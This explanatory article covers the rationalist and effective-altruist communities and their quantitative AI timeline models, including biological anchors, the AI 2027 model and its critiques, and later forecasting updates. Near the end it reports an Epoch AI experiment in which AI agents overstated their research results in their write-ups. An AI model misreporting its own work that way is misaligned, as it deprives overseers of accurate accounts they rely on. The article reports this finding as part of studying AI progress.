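# How rationalists and effective altruists forecast and prioritise AI risk

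## The two communities and the method they share

The rationalists and the effective altruists are overlapping communities that formed in the 2000s and early 2010s, mostly online and in English. Rationalists want to reason better, and effective altruists want to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Many in both groups worry that artificial intelligence will cause a global disaster, and many like to put numbers on their beliefs, even about events decades away. Those numbers have shaped careers, philanthropic grants and, more recently, government policy.

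### The rationalists

The rationalist community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. In the 2000s he published a long series of essays on the group blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, a forum he started in 2009. The essays, known as the Sequences, deal with the mistakes that people predictably make when they reason and with ways to correct for them. Yudkowsky also wrote a fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, whose hero investigates magic by experiment. In LessWrong's 2024 community survey, 22 per cent of respondents had found the site through the novel, more than through any other route.

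Yudkowsky cared about reasoning partly because he cared about AI. As The Standard noted in an October 2026 explainer, he has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) could wipe out humanity. He worries that such a system would pursue whatever goals it ended up with, and that people could not correct it if those goals were wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, works on that problem.

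### The effective altruists

Effective altruism goes back to an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972, partly in response to a famine in Bangladesh. If you pass a shallow pond where a child is drowning, almost everyone agrees that you must wade in, even though it will ruin your clothes. Singer adds that distance makes no moral difference, so the price of a suit is also no excuse for letting a child abroad die of a preventable disease.

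Unlike the person at the pond, who can see that wading in will work, a donor usually can't see whether a donation will help. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance, looked for the best charities with some colleagues and found little useful data. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, that is why they set up GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007.

Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. Ord had estimated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so he could cure around 42,000 people if he lived on a student's budget and gave away the rest of a professor's salary. That implies lifetime donations of roughly £1 million. In the first year 64 people joined and together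 pledged $21 million.

In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing a career that does good and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. The two projects then needed an umbrella charity. In December 2011 seventeen people voted on its name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism", which gave the movement its name. Large-scale money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, partnered with GiveWell in 2011. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, began operating independently in 2017 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

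MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, describes the movement as two projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then acting on the answer. He tentatively takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. He deliberately leaves out Singer's duty to give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent did not want the definition to demand any sacrifice. Under this definition, someone who gives very little but chooses the recipient with great care is still practising effective altruism.

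### Overlap and difference

The two groups shared members from early on. In 2014, 39 per cent of respondents to the first survey of effective altruists had originally heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2024 that share had dropped to single digits, and personal contacts and 80,000 Hours brought in the most people. Of the LessWrong users who answered the question for 2024, 26 per cent considered themselves effective altruists, 31 per cent said "sorta" and 43 per cent said no.

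Rationalism does not require its followers to give to charity. It has a website, meetups, workshops and a research institute, but no equivalent of effective altruism's 10 per cent pledge. Effective altruism also has charities, conferences, a careers service and a very rich donor. The politics of the two communities differ a little. About 70 per cent of effective altruists place themselves on the left and 7 per cent call themselves libertarian. Among LessWrong users, who answered a differently worded question, 36 per cent chose liberal and 28 per cent libertarian.

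In other respects the members look much alike. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that respondents to the effective altruism movement's 2024 survey were 68.8 per cent male, 75 per cent white and highly educated, with an average age of 32.4. Respondents to the LessWrong survey also had an average age of 32, and more than half worked or studied in computing. Both surveys relied on volunteers, 2,078 in the effective altruist survey and only 279 in the LessWrong one. Keen members are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire, and nobody has a membership list to check the results against.

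### Probabilities, updates and expected value

Rationalists and effective altruists use probability to mean a degree of belief. Giving an event a probability of 30 per cent means being as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from a bag of 30 red balls and 70 black ones. They use this definition because a question like "Will AI cause human extinction this century?" is about a century that happens only once, so the probability can't be measured by counting repeats, as it can with coins and dice. They think people should update their probabilities when they get new evidence, and choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

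A donor with $1 million is choosing between two charities. Charity A hands out malaria nets and, on good evidence, will save 200 lives with the money. Charity B wants to develop a vaccine, which the donor thinks has a 1 per cent chance of working. If it works, it will save 50,000 lives.

- Charity A: 1 × 200 = 200 expected lives
- Charity B: (0.01 × 50,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 500 expected lives

The rule favours the vaccine, even though 99 times out of 100 the money will save nobody.

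Now suppose an early trial of the vaccine goes badly before the donor has paid. A vaccine that was going to work might still have a trial this bad 25 per cent of the time; one that was never going to work would have it 70 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the new figure:

(0.01 × 0.25) / (0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.70) ≈ 0.0036

The chance of success is now about 0.36 per cent and the vaccine's expected value about 180 lives. The nets win.

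This way of thinking is sensible, but it can require more precision than intuition provides. The decision changes at 0.4 per cent. Nobody can tell 0.36 per cent from 1 per cent by gut feeling, yet a million dollars depended on the difference. With vaccines, the donor can at least look up how often earlier ones succeeded. MacAskill gives the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries as an example of a question that no randomised trial can settle, but he still considers it a proper subject for effective altruists to study with argument, models and whatever data exist.

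The usual test of a person's probabilities is calibration, or how well they match how often the events happen. If you give each of a hundred events a 20 per cent chance, about twenty should happen. In a small test of this in the 2024 LessWrong survey, users guessed the number of interconnected rail stations in greater Tokyo (Wikipedia's figure was 882) and stated the probability that their guess was within 10 per cent of the truth. On average they said about 20 per cent, but none of the roughly 240 guesses was within that range. A single question is weak evidence, since one shared misconception can mislead everyone at once, but the result suggests that people who are comfortable with percentages can still be poorly calibrated.

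Not everyone in these communities fully accepts expected-value reasoning, which treats saving 500 lives for certain and a 1 per cent chance of saving 50,000 as equally good. Respondents to the 2024 effective altruist survey on average neither agreed nor disagreed with being roughly risk-neutral in this way, even at higher odds of having no impact. They were more favourable towards supporting unlikely but high-impact projects in general.

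### The vocabulary of AI risk

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed half the world would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt, but a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if it killed few people. *P(doom)* is a half-joking term for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

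*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its supporters reason that people who will live in ten thousand years matter as much as people alive now, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that some things we do today affect whether they exist and how well they live. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, so longtermists care about it even when its probability is small. People who don't hold this view can still fear AI, since anyone who expects a disaster within twenty years has ordinary reasons to want to stop it.

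A *timeline* is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date at which a given level of AI arrives. A forecaster might give transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2032, 50 per cent by 2040 and 75 per cent by 2060. These dates are the quartiles of respondents' predictions for the "singularity" (roughly, runaway technological change) in the 2024 LessWrong survey, so they show the spread of opinion in a group rather than one forecaster's uncertainty. People often quote only the middle date of a timeline, which leaves out how uncertain the forecaster is.

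*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and the main dispute is how long it lasts. If it takes decades, people can watch systems fail in minor ways and fix them, but if it takes weeks, they have to solve the safety problem beforehand. Timelines matter to a funder for a similar reason, since paying for a student's doctorate makes sense if transformative AI is twenty years away but much less sense if it is three.

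### How AI became an effective altruist cause

In the 2000s AI risk was mostly a concern of Yudkowsky and his readers, along with a few philosophers. One was Nick Bostrom, who argued in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" that every delay in settling the stars could mean that an immense number of happy lives are never lived. He concluded that, with so much at stake, getting there safely matters far more than getting there quickly. His argument let effective altruists arrive at a concern about AI risk from their own premises. If the aim is to do the most good and the future is that large, a small cut in the risk of losing it may do more good than any number of malaria nets.

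The change was under way by 2014, the year of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which, according to the EA Forum, got many members interested in AI safety. In that year's survey, 71 per cent of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54 per cent supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (existential risk). The respondents' three favourite charities all worked on health or poverty in poor countries, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came fourth.

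The larger funders also turned towards existential risk. GiveWell had backed only global health and development, but from around 2014 Open Philanthropy increasingly made grants to reduce existential risk, and by 2022 longtermist and existential-risk work received 34.3 per cent of effective altruist funding. Billionaire donors had made money seem abundant, and AI safety was short of people with technical skill, so the movement's advisers talked less about earning a high salary to donate it and more about doing the work directly.

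The change was only partial. In the 2024 survey, 35 per cent called AI risk a top priority and 30 per cent said the same of global health and poverty. The most engaged members leaned further towards AI. But Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health still gets much more money (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

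### The FTX collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most famous convert to "earning to give", which means taking a lucrative job in order to donate the proceeds. He said this was why he had gone into finance, and his FTX Foundation became a significant funder of effective altruist projects. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

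Within the movement, the FTX crisis mainly damaged trust in leaders and institutions. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* cover 1,312 members who answered in December 2022. Some 58 per cent said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, and 31 per cent had lost substantial trust in its public figures. Only 25 per cent had new concerns about its principles. Average satisfaction with the community fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale, though the survey probably missed people who had already left in disgust. In a smaller follow-up a year later, satisfaction was a little lower again, and 31 per cent of respondents said they had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting the ideas.

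Recovery took about two years. Li (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, reports that engagement with the Centre's programmes declined moderately through 2023 and 2024 and then rose by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. Attendance at its main conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943. These are the Centre's own counts of its own users, so they measure the movement's core and are weak evidence of its reputation. Most of the public had no opinion of the movement to change, because few people had heard of it. *Pulse 2024*, a poll of American adults, found that 12 per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but its analysts judged that at most 2 per cent actually had. Many Americans may have first met the name in 2026, when Trump administration officials began attacking it.

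### Who belongs to neither

Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, and the Centre supports the movement without directing it. Rationalism is even less organised. The field of AI safety also includes people from outside both communities. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, began warning publicly about AI after long careers in academic research. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* treats alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, as a separate population from effective altruists. Even in the LessWrong survey for 2024, 47 per cent of those who answered did not count themselves part of the AI alignment community.

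Some people are harder to classify. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of effective altruism. But Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, is his former roommate, works at Anthropic, and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Bankman-Fried was also an early investor in Anthropic.

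## Models of when advanced AI will arrive

Most quantitative forecasts of advanced AI share one design. The forecaster picks something measurable that grows as AI improves, such as the amount of computation used to train a system, then estimates how much of it advanced AI will need and how fast it is growing. Together, those estimates give a date. The growth rate can usually be estimated from data, but the amount needed can't, because nobody has built advanced AI yet. Most arguments about these models are therefore about how much is needed.

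### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on "biological anchors" that used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. She measured computation in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer.

Ajeya Cotra assumed that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person of about 30 has lived for roughly 10⁹ seconds, so their brain has done about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the starting point for her *lifetime anchor*. Her *evolution anchor* is about 10⁴¹ FLOP because it counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors back to the first animals with neurons. She put four other anchors between these two. The *genome anchor* uses the amount of information in human DNA to estimate the size of the AI. The three *neural network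 anchors* assume an AI about as large as the brain and differ in how long it works on a task before getting feedback on whether it has succeeded. Longer tasks give feedback less often, so training on them takes more computation.

Cotra spread her probability over all six anchors, with most on the neural network ones. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford, assuming that its price would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached about 1 per cent of the largest economy's output.

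In Cotra's model, the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.32 each year after 2025, spending by 1.41 and the efficiency of algorithms by about 1.32. Together, these increase a developer's *effective compute*, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms, about 2.5 times a year. For any future year, Cotra added up the probability she had assigned to requirements that a developer could meet by then. The total was her probability that transformative AI would be affordable by that year, and it reached one half around 2050.

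Progress since then has been much faster than Cotra assumed. Thomas Kwa works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. His research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses current growth rates of 2.6x a year for compute and 5x a year for software efficiency, or 13x combined. A thousandfold increase takes almost eight years at Cotra's rate and under three at Kwa's. The software figure is an educated guess, and Kwa lists the measurement of algorithmic progress among the main uncertainties in timelines. But his compute growth alone would match Cotra's combined rate.

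Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, whose training requirement came from Cotra's method, originally gave a date of 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2022 Cotra also moved her median estimate earlier, to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI could transform the world once it automated AI research, a lower bar than automating every kind of work.

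Yudkowsky had objected to the whole approach in a December 2021 essay, which called biology-inspired forecasts "the trick that never works". He argued that a brain and an AI would use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses is almost no help in estimating how much an AI would need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected human-level AI to come from new methods, whose computing needs nobody could estimate beforehand.

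Forecasts based on the brain's processing speed have an awkward history. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used it to forecast human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project judges the record more kindly, because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg reasoned in a similar way around 2000 and both arrived at the late 2020s. Those dates look much more plausible now than they did then, but neither has come yet. Yudkowsky's main point still holds, because fast growth in compute is evidence about how soon developers will reach a given number of FLOP, not evidence that the brain is a good guide to which number they should aim for.

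### The model behind *AI 2027*

In March 2025 METR published another quantity that forecasters could extrapolate, the *time horizon*. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR timed people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. The best agents' time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

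A month later Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. It drew on a timelines model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. They forecast when the first *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of their two methods extrapolates the time horizon, starting from 15-minute tasks at 80 per cent success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster guessed the horizon that a superhuman coder would have, which Lifland put at 10 years and Jurkovic at a month and a half. They then shortened the time needed to reach it, because they expected better AI to speed up AI research. They also gave about 40 to 45 per cent probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than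 the one before.

That last assumption matters enormously. If the first doubling takes a time T, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. Added up forever, the series has a finite total:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + 0.729T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

So infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting level.

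In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code, pointing out that you could start with an AI whose time horizon was a nanosecond and still reach infinity on the same date. Getting from 15 minutes to 10 years of full-time work takes about 16 doublings, and getting there from 15 nanoseconds takes about 52. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that is a difference between 6 years and almost 20. If each doubling is instead 10 per cent quicker than the last, the two take about 37 and 45 months, so a starting time horizon sixty billion times shorter adds only eight months.

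titotal thought the published arguments for this curve were thin, and noted that the forecasters had not put any uncertainty on the 10 per cent. They should have, since at 5 per cent infinity comes after 90 months and at 15 per cent after 30. The past data can't settle the matter either. titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's 11 points, and both fitted about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months.

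The critique also covered the forecasters' preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps". This method estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and then adds time for the remaining gaps between that and real work. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use it and relied on dates they had entered themselves. Lifland replied that the fitted curve had informed those dates.

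titotal then ran the model backwards. The *AI 2027* team assumed that AI assistance made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it several times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. Run back to 2022, the same formula gave 0.6, as if researchers with AI tools were much slower than researchers with none. This turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, so that the number could never fall below 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the faulty version gave a speed-up of 3.06 where the intended one gave 1.87.

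### The reply and the corrections

The authors paid titotal $500, and in a longer reply at the end of 2025 they accepted some of the points. Fixing the interpolation bug delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about nine months. Combined with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own, the fix moved the median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027, a date the model had helped persuade many people to take seriously, fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

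They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes a person, so an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has no upper limit to its time horizon. If such an AI will ever exist, the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between tasks better than specialised knowledge does. Going from a time horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two.

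They answered the nanosecond objection by saying that the doubling time depends on the AI's level of ability. An AI with a much shorter horizon would be earlier on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting level must also lengthen the first doubling. That is a fair answer, but the date still depends on the present doubling time and on how much shorter each doubling is than the last, and the second of these is a judgement call.

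A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that an AI doesn't need an infinite time horizon to be superhuman, any more than a chess program needs to solve infinitely long puzzles. Forecasters could then keep the simpler assumption of ordinary exponential growth and set a lower threshold for superhuman AI, perhaps a time horizon of one month. The project called this position reasonable and said users of its new model can choose it.

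They also defended building models at all. People have to make decisions, such as whether to start law school, that involve a guess about AI whether or not they write it down. They argued that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group published a new model with a slightly easier milestone, the *Automated Coder*, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. With every input set to Lifland's median, the new model gave December 2031 for the old milestone, the superhuman coder. The old model had given January 2027 on its superexponential setting and September 2028 on its exponential one.

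By the AI Futures Project's account, about two years of the five-year gap to January 2027 come from giving early AI assistance less effect, partly because the old model ignored that software improvements get harder to find. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about a year, and so do new estimates of other inputs. The last year comes from counting the computers that researchers need for experiments, which the old model left out. The change therefore came mostly from revised reasoning, and only a little from new evidence about AI.

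The model has three stages.

**Automating coding.** The time horizon grows with effective compute, which grows with bigger training runs and better software. Human researchers, AI coders and experiments all improve the software. As AI takes over more of the coding, software improves faster and the next AI arrives sooner. Expected slowdowns in chip production, investment and hiring slow this progress. Running the model many times with different inputs gives a spread of dates.

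**Automating research judgement.** Once coding is automated, someone still has to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. The model's term for this skill is *research taste*. The stage ends with a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher, so that AI research no longer needs humans. The stage is short if AI already has decent taste when the Automated Coder arrives. It is long if the company has too few computers for its experiments, because faster coding doesn't help much when experiments have to wait for computers.

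During takeoff, AI improves AI. Progress explodes if each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, but fades if each takes longer, unless more compute becomes available. In the median case, with better research taste as the only source of progress, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. But in 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17 per cent doubling times shrink at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model, where each doubling took about 30 per cent less time than the last.

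Lifland's version gave a 26 per cent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, which he raised to 30 per cent to account for things the model leaves out, such as AI designing and building hardware. He raised the chance of making that transition within three years from 43 to 60 per cent. Kokotajlo doesn't trust the timelines half of the model very much, and he trusts the takeoff half even less.

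The forecasters also adjusted the dates. Lifland moved the arrival of the Automated Coder about a year and a half later, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. His final forecast was a 10 per cent chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50 per cent by mid-2032 and 90 per cent by 2085.

### How much depends on one input

The December model has 33 inputs, and Kwa found that changing one of them could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That input is again the shrinkage rate, which here sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. The time horizon that an Automated Coder needs is just as uncertain. Lifland and Kokotajlo extrapolated the same trend, but Lifland put the required horizon at about 125 years of human work, while Kokotajlo put it at three years and cut that to one in April 2026.

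Even the current position on the line is uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI gave METR's range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. To keep measuring, METR also needs ever longer tasks and people willing to be timed on them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027.

Kwa's answer was to drop the time horizon and build a model with eight inputs. He worked directly with the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly, and people must do the rest, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast:

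- f = 50 per cent: 2 times as fast
- f = 90 per cent: 10 times
- f = 99 per cent: 100 times

The last few tasks therefore matter most. Kwa assumed that f was 25 to 50 per cent in January 2026 and rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. He deliberately left out shrinking doubling times and kept f below 100 per cent. The median simulation still passed 99 per cent automation in 2032.

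Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down. His model is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's and omits its most controversial input, but gives a date in the same decade. This offers the project's forecast some support but not independent confirmation, because Kwa based his model on theirs and took his inputs from "educated guesses" in other timelines models and from asking around. He spent about 15 hours on it and says he doesn't put too much weight on the exact dates.

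### Three anchors

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying on the time horizon alone. Its model now has three ways of setting the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and each author chooses how to weight them.

The time horizon measures coding ability fairly directly, but nobody knows how long the horizon must be for an Automated Coder. Revenue is a concrete figure, but it is only loosely connected to coding ability. The forecasters fit a curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to the ability of its models, then guess how much revenue a company would have when it gets an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their December post used a cruder version, which started with AI revenue of about $20 billion and extended its growth of 4.1x a year. At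 that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

The authors' favourite is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. With an uplift of 1, AI gives no help, so they track uplift minus 1, which leaves only the help. If that quantity doubles at a steady pace, the wait for an Automated Coder is:

months = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift at the finish − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

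Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of 5 months and an Automated Coder at 20x. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that is May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at the finish | Months to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 |
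| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 |

The finish line, which caused much trouble with the time horizon, now hardly matters, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. The uncertainty is now about the present, which people can in principle measure.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work have so far differed widely. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join an experiment that might take it away. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff put the uplift at 4x on average. Seven months earlier they had said 1.25x, which implies that the extra speed was doubling every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened that to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model at the time was unusually good for its date, and then to 5 months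 because colleagues expected slower growth. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and AI company staff have reasons to be enthusiastic. If they overestimate by the same factor each time, the growth rate is still roughly right, but the current uplift is lower than they report.

Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three anchors gave him about the same date, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results first. The agreement should reassure others less, because he chose all the inputs and already had a settled view of when AI would arrive. The authors say they may have leaned towards that view without noticing.

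### How the medians have moved

The table gives the two main authors' median dates for AGI, meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
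| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

The forecasts have changed more over a longer period. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of 2020, and 2027 from late 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

Early in 2026 several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its predicted date for the end of the world. The team's forecasts did move later, as the table shows, but part of the reported delay came from comparing two different statistics. The year 2027 was the team's mode, the single most likely year for advanced AI to arrive, while the new figures were medians, the dates by which arrival had a 50% chance. A forecast with a long tail of later dates has a median well after its mode. The team had made neither its old medians nor its new modes easy to find, and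 when Lifland described the scenario in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he still left open whether "most likely" should mean the median or the mode.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about 18 months earlier. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier still and was the project's latest as of late November 2026.

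In August the authors also made all their forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Their documents had previously implied that they were allowing for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, although some of them were not. The new condition separates the technical question from the political one, but the forecasts no longer predict when anything will actually happen. Readers who think that governments or companies may slow AI down have to account for that separately. The forecasts are also harder to check, since a missed date could mean either that the model was wrong or that AI was deliberately slowed.

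### Does AI speed up AI research?

All of these dates rely on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a direct test of part of this loop. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents were given thousands of dollars' worth of computer time and asked to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, because it was too new. Their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups.

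AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the same conclusion. Agents make progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but AI research is often messier. In two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

A month after Epoch AI's test, METR published a months-long investigation inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its central finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

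It is harder to show that AI caused the speed-up, because progress can speed up for other reasons. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth on its capabilities index had already nearly doubled in April 2024, around when companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). METR's comparison period starts just before that change, though, so the earlier speed-up can't explain much of the new one. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted its analysis of what might hold progress back.

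OpenAI's figures help to reconcile the two results. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. People remained central to the work. An assistant that does half the routine tasks well can speed up a laboratory a great deal without having any good research ideas.

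The evidence for the coding stage of the AI Futures Model is now fairly strong, and the evidence for research taste is mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Lifland and a co-author cite as a reason to expect faster progress, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research taste. But those tasks had checkable answers, and agents already do well on tasks of that kind. Epoch AI tested a single invention and only a few models, so its results can't rule out a quick improvement. They do suggest that in October the step from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher was still long.

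### How much does compute matter?

Cotra's method and its successors measure progress in effective compute, which combines the size of training runs with the quality of the software. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates of this compute had typically been too high. The 10²⁶ figure is only about a hundred times the computation that Cotra attributed to a human brain growing up.

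If outsiders have overestimated training compute, they have probably underestimated how fast software was improving, because the two together have to account for the same progress. This seems to suit the AI Futures Model, since most of the progress towards AGI in most of its simulations comes from software, but it also makes the split between compute and software less certain. The split matters particularly for later dates, because modellers expect growth in compute to slow around 2030, and the slowdown affects a forecast less if it relies more on software.

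Kaplan's figures also show that a single number can describe a model badly. He was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit AI development partly by *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training, before reinforcement learning. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), Kaplan's article gives OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 practically the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1.

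Effective compute is a broader measure than pretraining loss because it can count gains from reinforcement learning as better software, but the AI Futures Project has run into a similar problem. In August, the project wrote that treating training compute as the only number that determines ability seemed "increasingly fraught", and the model's website now shows the capabilities index by default.

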